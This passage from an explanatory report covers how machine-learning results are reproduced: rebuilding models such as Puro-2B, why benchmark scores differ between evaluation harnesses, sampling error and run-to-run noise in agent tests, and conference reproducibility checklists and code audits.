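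Both explanations can be true, and neither makes reinforcement learning useless. But a Qwen base model's improvement on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a new algorithm or dataset taught the model anything. Some projects also underestimated the starting model's ability, for instance by using a prompt format it handled poorly, so part of the reported gain came only from the model learning to present its answers properly.

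This objection applies less to Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO than to the small projects. Their target was another Qwen model, so memorised questions would have helped both sides of the comparison. Open-Reasoner-Zero also scored 36.0 percent on AIME 2025, which was held months after Qwen2.5 came out, so that score can't come from having seen the questions in pretraining. It scored much higher on the 2024 contest, at 48.1 percent, and the gap could reflect memorised 2024 questions, harder 2025 questions or both. Anyone repeating this kind of work should include a run with random rewards, a base model from another family, and at least one test newer than the base model.

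### Puro-2B: matching a score on a budget

In their paper's title, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University call their model, Puro-2B, a "Poor Lab's Qwen2-1.5B" for under $5,090, a pun on the RTX 5090 gaming GPUs they used. They did not try to rebuild Qwen2-1.5B the way its developer, Alibaba, built it, and could not have, because Alibaba has not published the data. They used the layout of the later Qwen3-1.7B, a different optimizer, 8-bit arithmetic and mostly public datasets. The cheaper of their two main models trained on 0.92 trillion tokens, compared with about 7 trillion for Alibaba's model.

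That model cost about $4,400 and narrowly beats Qwen2-1.5B on the average of 15 tests, 55.5 to 55.1. It trails on the four mathematics and programming tests, averaging 38.6 against Qwen2-1.5B's 40.3. It leads by 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and without that test Qwen2-1.5B would be slightly ahead overall. The $6,900 model has a clearer advantage, averaging 57.8, but exceeds the budget in the title.

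The reported cost covers only one run of the final recipe and leaves out data preparation, trial runs, failed runs and evaluation. The team calculated its price of $0.31 per GPU-hour by spreading its own hardware and electricity costs over five years, because NVIDIA's licence terms mean that few companies openly rent out this GPU. Those terms also prevented the team from publishing a small change to NVIDIA's driver software that more than doubled the speed of communication between machines. The recipe runs without this change, but more slowly.

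Luo and colleagues chose their data partly by training a small model on each candidate dataset and looking at its benchmark scores, and they picked the final version of the $6,900 model because it scored highest on the 15 tests. This is normal practice, but it favours their model on those tests. They also acknowledge that they have not checked the whole training set for test questions. However, they found that one part of the recipe, saving the better data for later, still helped after further training on data from which they had removed overlaps with the tests. It raised the GSM8K score by 1.8 points, averaged over three seeds.

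Puro-2B reproduces a level of performance, much as nanochat does, but provides almost no information about how Alibaba made Qwen2. It does show that reaching this level costs roughly $4,400 in GPU time for a team with cheap hardware and a tested recipe. Puro-2B's data, code and checkpoints are public, so its results are much easier to reproduce than Qwen2's.

### What a rebuild can establish

A successful rebuild shows that the published description, together with whatever the rebuilders added, is enough to reach the score. It also puts an upper limit on the cost. It cannot show that the original team used the same additions, since Hu's and Yu's teams took different routes. If the rebuilders publish their ablations, readers learn which gaps mattered, which is often the most useful part of the post. The findings about Adam from Huang's team are useful to anyone who moves a training program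 between software libraries, even though few people now need OpenAI's 2019 code.

A failed rebuild is much weaker evidence, because there are so many ways to fail. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a result is real. A team reimplementing it from an incomplete paper might have a 50 percent chance of success if it is real, and a 5 percent chance of getting the score anyway if it is not. After a failure, the reader should still be about 68 percent sure:

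(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.68

If the team instead had the original code and data, and a 95 percent chance of reproducing a real result, the same failure would leave the reader only 17 percent sure that the result was real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a result when the description is more complete, so a developer who withholds the recipe also makes the result harder to refute.

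A failed reproduction is stronger evidence when the team first reproduced a known baseline, when several independent teams fall short by a similar amount, or when the original developers help and still can't find the cause. A single low score early in a project is very weak evidence. If Yu's team had stopped at plain GRPO, it could have reported in good faith that DeepSeek's method gives 30 percent on AIME 2024 instead of 47.

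## Reproducing benchmark scores

A rebuilt model can score below the original even when its training went well, because the two teams may have tested their models differently. Different testers get different scores even from the same weights, since a benchmark's name identifies the questions but testers must choose how to prompt the model and mark its answers.

### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

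In 2023 Hugging Face's public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, included MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had far lower MMLU scores on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running the same models through three programs: the benchmark creators' original code, which Meta had adapted; HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford; and the non-profit EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

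| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts were almost identical, except that the harness left out a line naming the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other token was more probable. HELM took the most probable next token of any kind and gave the model the point only if that token was the right letter. The harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together. This method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points, put Falcon-40B ahead of it, and raised GPT-NeoX-20B from roughly the level of guessing to 33 percent.

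Someone with a perfect reproduction of LLaMA-65B could have tested it with the harness, compared the result with Meta's paper and concluded that the training had failed. Volunteers then rewrote the harness's version of MMLU to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rescoring all the models. In the leaderboard discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user also blamed a tokenization fault in the version of the harness then in use, and estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points.

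### Likelihood or generated text

A program can score a multiple-choice question from the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without having the model write an answer. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program measures the probability of each option's text. In the other common format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both formats on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the harder part of ARC, Mistral-7B scored 50.1 percent with the cloze format and 72.4 percent with letters. On the easier part, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 percent with the cloze format and 26.5 percent with letters. Its low score with letters was evidently due to trouble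 with lettered options, since it answered most of the same questions correctly in the cloze format.

The cloze format needs a further decision, because a long answer is usually less probable than a short one. Many programs therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters *c*:

score = ln *P*(answer | question) / *c*

If a 5-character answer has a log-probability of −4 and a 20-character answer has −10, the short answer has the higher total, but the long one scores higher per character (−0.5 against −0.8). Another method takes the answer's log-probability given the question and subtracts its log-probability after a bare prompt without the question. This helps when the right answer uses words that the model rarely writes.

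On mathematics and programming benchmarks, the model has to write its answer. A program then extracts the result, and a crude program may reject 1/2 when the reference answer is 0.5. Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or simulate a customer, and replacing that model can also change the score.

### Settings, attempts and providers

Instruction-tuned models score lower without their chat template, and Marin 32B's odd GSM8K result showed that a base model's score can also depend on the prompt format. Temperature and the token limit affect scores too.

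Comparisons also go wrong when testers give models different numbers of attempts. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one try, and testers often estimate it by averaging many tries. Pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds, and majority voting counts only the most common answer. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in 2023, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.0 percent, based on 32 written-out solutions per question, with GPT-4's one-attempt score of 86.4 percent. With one attempt and five examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites Google's comparison as an example of non-standard prompting that makes scores hard to compare.

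Testers who cannot run a large open-weight model usually pay a hosting company for access. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, identifies the choice of host as the largest source of variation in open models' scores. Some hosts returned empty answers or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. In one case, the service that forwarded requests to the host did not pass on the reasoning-effort setting, so the open-weight model gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

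Some differences in set-up have no clear effect on scores. Epoch AI found that four widely used programs each use a different prompt for GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions, and that their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, which is within the noise for a test of that size. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found no significant differences between developers' own GPQA scores and its reruns. This is evidence against gross exaggeration, but with so few questions, a developer could gain a few points from favourable settings without producing a significant difference.

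### What the harness and OLMES standardise

EleutherAI's harness can run almost any benchmark on any model, with a default set-up for each benchmark. Ai2 designed OLMES as a fixed standard, and *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why one was needed. On the harder part of ARC, the Open LLM Leaderboard showed Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B almost level, at 59.4 and 60.2 percent. Meta's model card put them 11 points apart, at 67.6 and 78.6 percent. Both sources included 25 examples in the prompt, but the leaderboard used the cloze format, while Meta had the models answer with a letter.

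| | EleutherAI's harness | OLMES, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any benchmark, including generated answers | Ten multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Basis for the defaults | First, what teams that train models agree on; then the benchmark's official code | Earlier studies and experiments on 15 base models |
| Examples in the prompt | Set for each benchmark; users can change them | Five hand-picked examples for each benchmark |
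| Cloze or letters | Depends on the benchmark | Both, and the higher score counts |
| Questions | All, unless the user sets a limit | A fixed random 1,000 from most sets of more than 1,500; all of MMLU |
| MMLU average | Every question counts equally | Every subject counts equally |

OLMES tests each model in both the lettered multiple-choice format and the cloze format because models learn to use lettered options during training. An earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored no better than chance with lettered options until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already rising. But the cloze format alone can understate a strong model's ability. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0 percent on the harder part of ARC in the cloze format and 93.7 percent with lettered options.

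The two groups disagree about how to average MMLU scores. Biderman and colleagues call the average over questions correct because the official script uses it, and warn that the choice can change a score by several points. Gu and colleagues prefer the average over subjects because it better reflects the range of fields, and found that the choice usually makes little difference. Either average is defensible, but readers need to know which one a report used.

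Reproducing a score requires the harness's version as well as its name, because two careful teams using different versions could give a model different questions. In version 0.4.6, EleutherAI changed how the harness joins text to chat templates and listed the change as incompatible with earlier behaviour. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list the fixes in version 0.4.12, from May 2026. Earlier code had corrupted GPQA answers that contained brackets and dropped the body of the question in RACE, a reading test. It had also put the example answers for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into the user's part of the conversation.

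Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) describes a successor to OLMES, released in June 2026. The program also tests agents, and it separates benchmark definitions from the software that runs the model, so a tester can change one without changing the other.

### Agents and the machines they run on

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its own code. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair 500 reported faults in Python projects, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's result by up to 11 percent and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15 percent.

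Testers don't always run the same tasks either. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for 484. If a model solves 70 percent of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be between about 67 and 71 percent.

In a 2026 case, Anthropic engineers' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. The company's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference to how strictly each system enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor limits. Anthropic's cluster killed a task as soon as it exceeded the limits, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

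The engineers then ran one Claude model under six sets of resource limits. With strict enforcement, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. At three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1 percent, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, infrastructure failures fell to 0.5 percent and the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement, because the extra memory let agents use methods that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages instead of writing a short program.

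Tight and generous resource limits test somewhat different skills. Anthropic recommends publishing both the resources each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system kills it. It also recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the set-ups match.

### Sampling error

Even with identical settings, a score on a test as short as AIME, with its 30 questions, is imprecise. If a model's true success rate is *p* and it tries each of *N* questions once, the standard error of its score is

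√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For a true rate of 50 percent on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 32 to 68 percent. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points.

Many developers answer this problem by averaging repeated attempts, but that removes only part of the error. Let *V* be the variance of the model's success rate from question to question, and *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*) within each question. With *K* attempts per question, the standard error becomes

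√((*V* + *W*/*K*) / *N*)

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of correctly answering half of the possible questions and a 10 percent chance on the other half. Then *V* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. On 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points with one attempt per question, 7.5 with ten, and 7.3 with 64. More attempts cannot bring the standard error below 7.3, because a different set of 30 questions might have been easier or harder for this model.

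A team that only wants to reproduce a published score uses the same 30 questions, so variation between questions doesn't add to the standard error, which is √(*W*/(*NK*)). In the example, that is 5.5 points for one attempt and 0.7 for 64. If the original and reproducing teams both average 64 attempts, a gap of more than about 2 points suggests that their settings or weights differ. The same average would still be a poor estimate of the model's score on next year's competition, which will have different questions.

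Biderman and colleagues draw the same distinction. The error that the harness prints by default estimates how much the score would change with new questions of the same kind. The harness gets this estimate by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. Testers have to run the model several times to learn how much the score changes from run to run.

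Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the noise. Suppose each gets about half of 1,000 questions right. If their results were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.2 points. But if one model is right and the other wrong on only 100 questions, the standard error is about √100/1,000, or 1 point. Ai2 built this question-by-question comparison into its new program, which also prints the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect.

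### Retesting claims about reasoning

After DeepSeek released R1, many small teams announced that reinforcement learning had improved DeepSeek's smaller models. To test these claims, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured how much scores changed for reasons unrelated to the model. They ran each of nine models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, with 20 seeds on three mathematics tests, and then varied one setting at a time.

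Changing the temperature shifted a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, shifted it by up to 8. On AIME 2024, one model's score also varied by up to 8 points among five computer clusters. Part of that gap must be chance, because noisy averages differ even when the hardware is the same. The paper gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, but its results table shows at most 9 on AIME. The lower figure is more plausible, because a score based on 30 independent answers cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. The 15 is probably the range from the lowest run to the highest.

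In the second step, Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored the published models on rented A100 GPUs, using the same program for all of them and settings suited to each. They used ten seeds for the AIME tests and three for MATH-500. The table shows scores for some of the models trained from DeepSeek's smallest model, with standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
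|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but none were reproduced. DeepScaleR's gain was reproduced on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. FastCuRL improved less on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which the paper interprets as overfitting to familiar tests. The paper also counts STILL-3 among the failures, but this is less certain. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of √((4.8² + 5.5²)/10), or 2.3 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The gain was only 1.7 points on the 2025 questions, so it may have been specific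 to the older test.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 73.5 on MATH-500, up from the base model's 51.7. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 74.7. The test questions were probably in Qwen's training data, so any gain on MATH-500 is hard to interpret. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7-billion-parameter model beat the instruction-tuned Qwen on five of six tests.

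Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on written-out reasoning is more dependable than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 30.5 and 26.0 percent on the two AIME tests, while the Qwen model it started from scored 12.3 and 7.3. But OpenThinker was trained on answers written by R1, which gained its ability largely through reinforcement learning, so a developer without such a teacher can't use this comparison to choose between the methods.

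### Randomness in agent tests

Repeated runs of an agent can diverge at more points than those of a model that answers a question once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

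The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation, partly because of the batch effects that also make chatbots' answers vary. It could also lower scores. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero.

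In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B generated the same 93 tokens before the wording of its next step diverged slightly. One run searched a single file and later put the repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

If single runs have a standard deviation σ, the number of runs needed for each agent to detect a true difference δ is about

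*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With the study's typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Many papers report gains of this size from a single run.

An average score also doesn't show how dependable an agent is. DeepSWE-preview with its original scaffold solved an average of 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9 percent in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting all three figures. The 52.9 percent figure matters to someone who can check several solutions and keep a good one, while the 15.5 percent figure matters to someone who has to trust whatever the agent returns.

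OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because contamination has increased. Contamination weakens claims about ability more than it weakens this study, because the study compares each agent only with itself. The amount of noise could still differ on other tasks and with stronger models.

### The minimum evaluation record

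The exact prompts and raw outputs are the most useful things to publish. Outsiders can then correct a scoring error without rerunning the model and calculate confidence intervals that the original team left out. Stanford CRFM publishes both the prompts and the outputs for every MMLU result on HELM.

A report should also state which average a confidence interval estimates. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model had a mean score of 28.7 percent over ten runs on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 25 to 32 percent for its average on those 30 questions. An interval for its average on all questions of the same kind would be much wider, and calculating it requires the results for each question.

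| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision of the weights and number format, or the provider and date |
| Questions | Dataset version, and any questions left out |
| Prompts | The full text sent to the model, including examples and chat template |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, token limit and reasoning effort |
| Outputs | Every raw answer and its mark, including errors and timeouts; for likelihood tests, the probability of each option |
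| Marking | The extraction code or likelihood formula, and any model used as a judge |
| Versions | Harness commit, serving software and hardware |
| Agent set-up | Scaffold, tools, internet access, time limit, guaranteed memory and the limit at which the system kills a task |
| Runs | Attempts per question, the score of each run, and how the team combined them |
| Interval | Its width, and whether it covers new runs, new questions or both |

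## Checklists, replication studies and code audits of published papers

A full evaluation record helps only if somebody checks it, and conference reviewers rarely have time to run an author's code. Conferences rely mostly on checklists that authors fill in about their own work. After publication, other researchers rebuild the method or audit the code for only a small share of papers.

### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

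In 2019 the NeurIPS conference began asking authors for code, made them complete a checklist, and invited the public to reproduce accepted papers. It expected but did not require code for accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm, and authors could wait until the final version to supply it. Pineau and colleagues found that 40 percent of papers had code at submission and 74.4 percent had it in the final version, compared with under half in 2018. ICML, another large conference, encouraged code and told authors that it would count in the acceptance decision. 67 percent of ICML papers had code that year, so the exact wording of the policy may not matter much.

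In the conference's survey, reviewers reported receiving code in 5,298 cases. They looked at it in fewer than half of these (2,255) and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they had no code but wished they had.

On the checklist, authors said that they described their method clearly in 97 percent of submissions and defined their measures in 87 percent. In 36 percent, they said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many authors must have thought that their experiments did not need error bars. Of the reviewers, 34 percent found the answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to have a better chance of acceptance, but this may be because careful authors write better papers.

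After the decisions, people from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 of the papers, many of them as a course project. NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of the reports, and the journal *ReScience C* published a small selection. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate a success rate from the reports because they found the results too nuanced for a single score. They also wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

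### Did checklists change what authors disclose?

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, published between 2014 and 2024, for seven kinds of information, such as code, data and hardware details. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

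Most of this improvement began before the checklists. For each kind of information at each conference, the team compared yearly improvement before and after the conference introduced its checklist or, at ICLR, an optional reproducibility statement. Improvement sped up in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance.

Hardware was the exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that described their hardware had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, and after the checklist it grew by 11.7. A reminder is enough to get authors to name a GPU, which takes almost no effort, but it doesn't reduce the work of releasing code.

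The comparison is somewhat unfair to checklists, since a share that is already high can't keep rising at the same rate, and 91 percent of experimental papers used open datasets by 2024. A checklist at one conference may also have changed habits at the others. The study didn't measure the quality of the code, because the language model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link.

### Today's NeurIPS checklist

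The current checklist has 16 questions on topics such as limitations, computing resources, statistical significance and licences. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The guidelines do not require code, but they call for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a new model, this can be access to a hosted copy, which lets outsiders repeat the tests but not the training. Reviewers cannot reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark.

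*It's All Training* (2026), a preprint from PleIAs, the French company behind Common Corpus, includes a completed checklist that illustrates what a "yes" can mean. The researchers trained small models on synthetic text derived mostly from Wikipedia. They answered yes to the question of whether the paper provides open access to data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. They explained that the submission came with 5,000 rows of the dataset, some evaluation code and the weights of one model, and that the full dataset would follow. They did not release the code for training or data generation. They also answered yes on statistical significance, although their benchmark scores come from single runs.

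The justifications openly state what is missing, but someone who only counted the answers would list this paper as having open data and code. The guidelines encourage such answers by warning that a "no" on disclosing how to reproduce the results "will not be perceived well by the reviewers".

Automatic checks of checklist answers have a similar weakness. The AI tool NeurIPS Checklist Assistant compares authors' answers with the manuscript but doesn't run any code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that in one test, rewriting only the justifications improved the assessments of otherwise unchanged papers.

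The ACM awards different badges for different amounts of checking. "Artifacts Available" means that the authors have put their material in a public archive, even if nobody else has run it. For "Artifacts Evaluated", reviewers examine the material and try it out. For "Results Reproduced", another team must obtain the main results using the authors' material, and for "Results Replicated", it must do so without that material. A paper can have one badge and not another, so it matters which ones it has. Reproducing or replicating results is expensive, especially for large language models.

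A checklist is easier to verify when it covers each result separately. For STAI-X 2026, a conference where Dong's team checked 36 papers, authors filled in one row for every experimental figure and table. Each row listed the command that produces the result, the expected output and running time, how much the output could differ, and whether outsiders could reproduce all, part or none of the result. A reviewer or an AI agent can run the command and compare the output. The conference also kept papers with unresolved problems out of the proceedings, a penalty that a questionnaire lacks.

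### Reimplementing 255 papers

Early researchers also tried to judge reproducibility from what papers disclosed. Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo surveyed 400 randomly chosen papers from two AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, published between 2013 and 2016. For each paper, they recorded 20 facts by hand, such as whether it stated a hypothesis, shared its training data or named its software. Later authors quote Gundersen and Kjensmo's estimate that 26 percent of this research was reproducible. The two researchers based that estimate on documentation alone, without rerunning the experiments.

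*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes Raff's attempts between 2012 and 2017 to reimplement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. An attempt normally counted as a success if Raff's program confirmed at least 75 percent of the paper's claims. For claims of large speedups, the same order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claim of 700-fold. By these rules, 162 attempts (63.5 percent) succeeded.

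Raff then tested which of 26 features were associated with successful reproduction. The last column below gives the *p*-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the feature made no difference.

| Feature | Link with success | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Every paper that needed only one reading succeeded | 1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Theory or experiment | Mainly theoretical papers did worse | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
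| Replies from the authors | 22 of 26 succeeded with a reply, 1 of 24 without | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Settings | Papers that specified them did better | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Length of the program | Methods that needed less code did better | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Computing power | No paper that needed a cluster succeeded | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pseudocode | Detailed pseudocode, or none, did better than a terse list of steps | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
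| Equations per page | Fewer was better | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | More was better | 0.010 |

The paper's topic mattered too, although Raff warns that this may reflect one person's expertise. The year of publication, the venue and whether the paper had an appendix made no significant difference.

Some of these links are weaker than they look. With 26 tests and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, one or two features would probably pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests gives 0.0019, and the results for equations and tables do not meet it. The link with readability is almost circular, because Raff measured readability by how many readings it took to write a nearly complete program. The effect of replies may be partly selection, since Pineau and colleagues suggest that authors who know their results are sound may be more willing to help.

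The link with settings is more useful because any author can list their settings. The result for clusters is discouraging for people working on large models, but the study ended in 2017, before today's training software existed.

Papers whose authors had released code were no more likely to be reproduced. Raff deliberately ignored that code, so the result doesn't show whether code helps with reproduction. It suggests only that authors who share code don't describe their methods more clearly than others do.

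Raff made all 255 attempts alone, many of them for a software library he maintains. Another programmer might have succeeded with different papers. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so some of the 93 failures may only be unfinished.

### With and without the authors' code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and three colleagues later tested directly whether sharing code helps others reproduce a paper's results. They chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data.

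The samples are tiny, and if code made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 6 percent of the time. Many attempts without code failed because the 40 hours ran out, so the study partly measures how much time code saves. Poor data descriptions did more harm than poor code documentation. Attempts tended to fail when the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, or when the authors didn't explain how they split the data for training and testing.

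Coakley's team used these rates to estimate how much AI research is reproducible. In 2024, 64 percent of experimental papers shared code and used open data, and another 27 percent had only open data:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation gives 28 percent for 2014. The increase in sharing is real, but the 64 percent estimate is uncertain because the 0.86 rate comes from seven papers and has a 95 percent interval of about 0.49 to 0.97. The calculation also assumes that a paper from 2024 is as easy to rerun as one from 2012, and it counts a link to half the code the same as a link to all of it.

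### AuditOwl: comparing papers with their code

A link to a repository reveals little about its contents. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined the code itself in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They built an AI pipeline called AuditOwl and used it on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

For each paper, an AI agent searches the repository for the code behind the paper's claims and results. It reports discrepancies, citing the relevant places in the paper and the code. For about half of its findings, the agent also writes a small program that checks the problem. Each finding is then challenged in a separate pass to remove false alarms.

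The pipeline retrieved code for 87 of the 100 papers. For 8 percent of the 100, it found the code that produced every result it traced. Given the sample size, the figure for all experimental papers in the main track could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. The pipeline raised 609 discrepancies in the 87 repositories, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most concerned missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. The rest included programming bugs and serious errors of method.

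Eleven machine learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings, drawn from 30 papers. They considered two (1.7 percent) incorrect and 12 (10 percent) either incorrect or trivial. If those 120 are typical, about 550 of the 609 discrepancies are real and worth mentioning. A simple 95 percent interval for the 10 percent figure runs from 6 to 17 percent, but it ignores the fact that several findings came from each paper.

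The experts judged only what the pipeline had reported, so their verdicts do not measure how much it missed. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) assembled 635 discrepancies between papers and code, 92 of them real and the rest artificial, to test how well language models find them. The best result on the real ones was 43 of 92 (46.7 percent), according to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford presentation. AuditOwl is a different system and may do better, but it probably missed some discrepancies too.

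### What a discrepancy means

A discrepancy between a paper and its released code, or a missing part of the code, does not show that the result is wrong. Suppose a paper gives a learning rate of 0.001 and the code has 0.0003. The authors may have mistyped the number in the paper or changed the code after the experiment. The reported score could be correct in either case, but someone who follows the paper may not reproduce it.

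Missing code is also less damaging than one might expect from the 8 percent figure, at least for small experiments. Gundersen's team found that gaps in the code did not seem to prevent reproduction as long as some of it was available, though this again rests on seven papers. Missing data preparation code is more serious than a missing script for a minor figure, because without it another team may never get the same numbers.

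A result can be wrong even when its repository is complete. AuditOwl traces each result to code but does not repeat the whole experiment. The code can also match the paper when the method itself is bad, such as choosing the best model by its score on the test questions.

Dong and colleagues measured how often a failed check indicated a problem that authors should fix. At STAI-X, their AI agent checked 133 figures and tables and failed to reproduce 85. It judged that 68 of those failures required no action from the authors. A check can fail because the data are private or because the full run takes longer than the conference allows, and the authors may have said so on their checklist. Of the 48 successful checks, three still led to a request for an explanation or a repair. Human reviewers approved 20 requests across ten papers and later closed them all, although in some cases nobody had verified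 the full result.

A successful rerun can mean little if the script only prints previously saved numbers. A reproduction report should therefore state whether the checker started from saved results, a trained model or the original training data.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Teachers soon built courses around it, including one at the University of Amsterdam on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. The 2019 NeurIPS challenge was the third edition.

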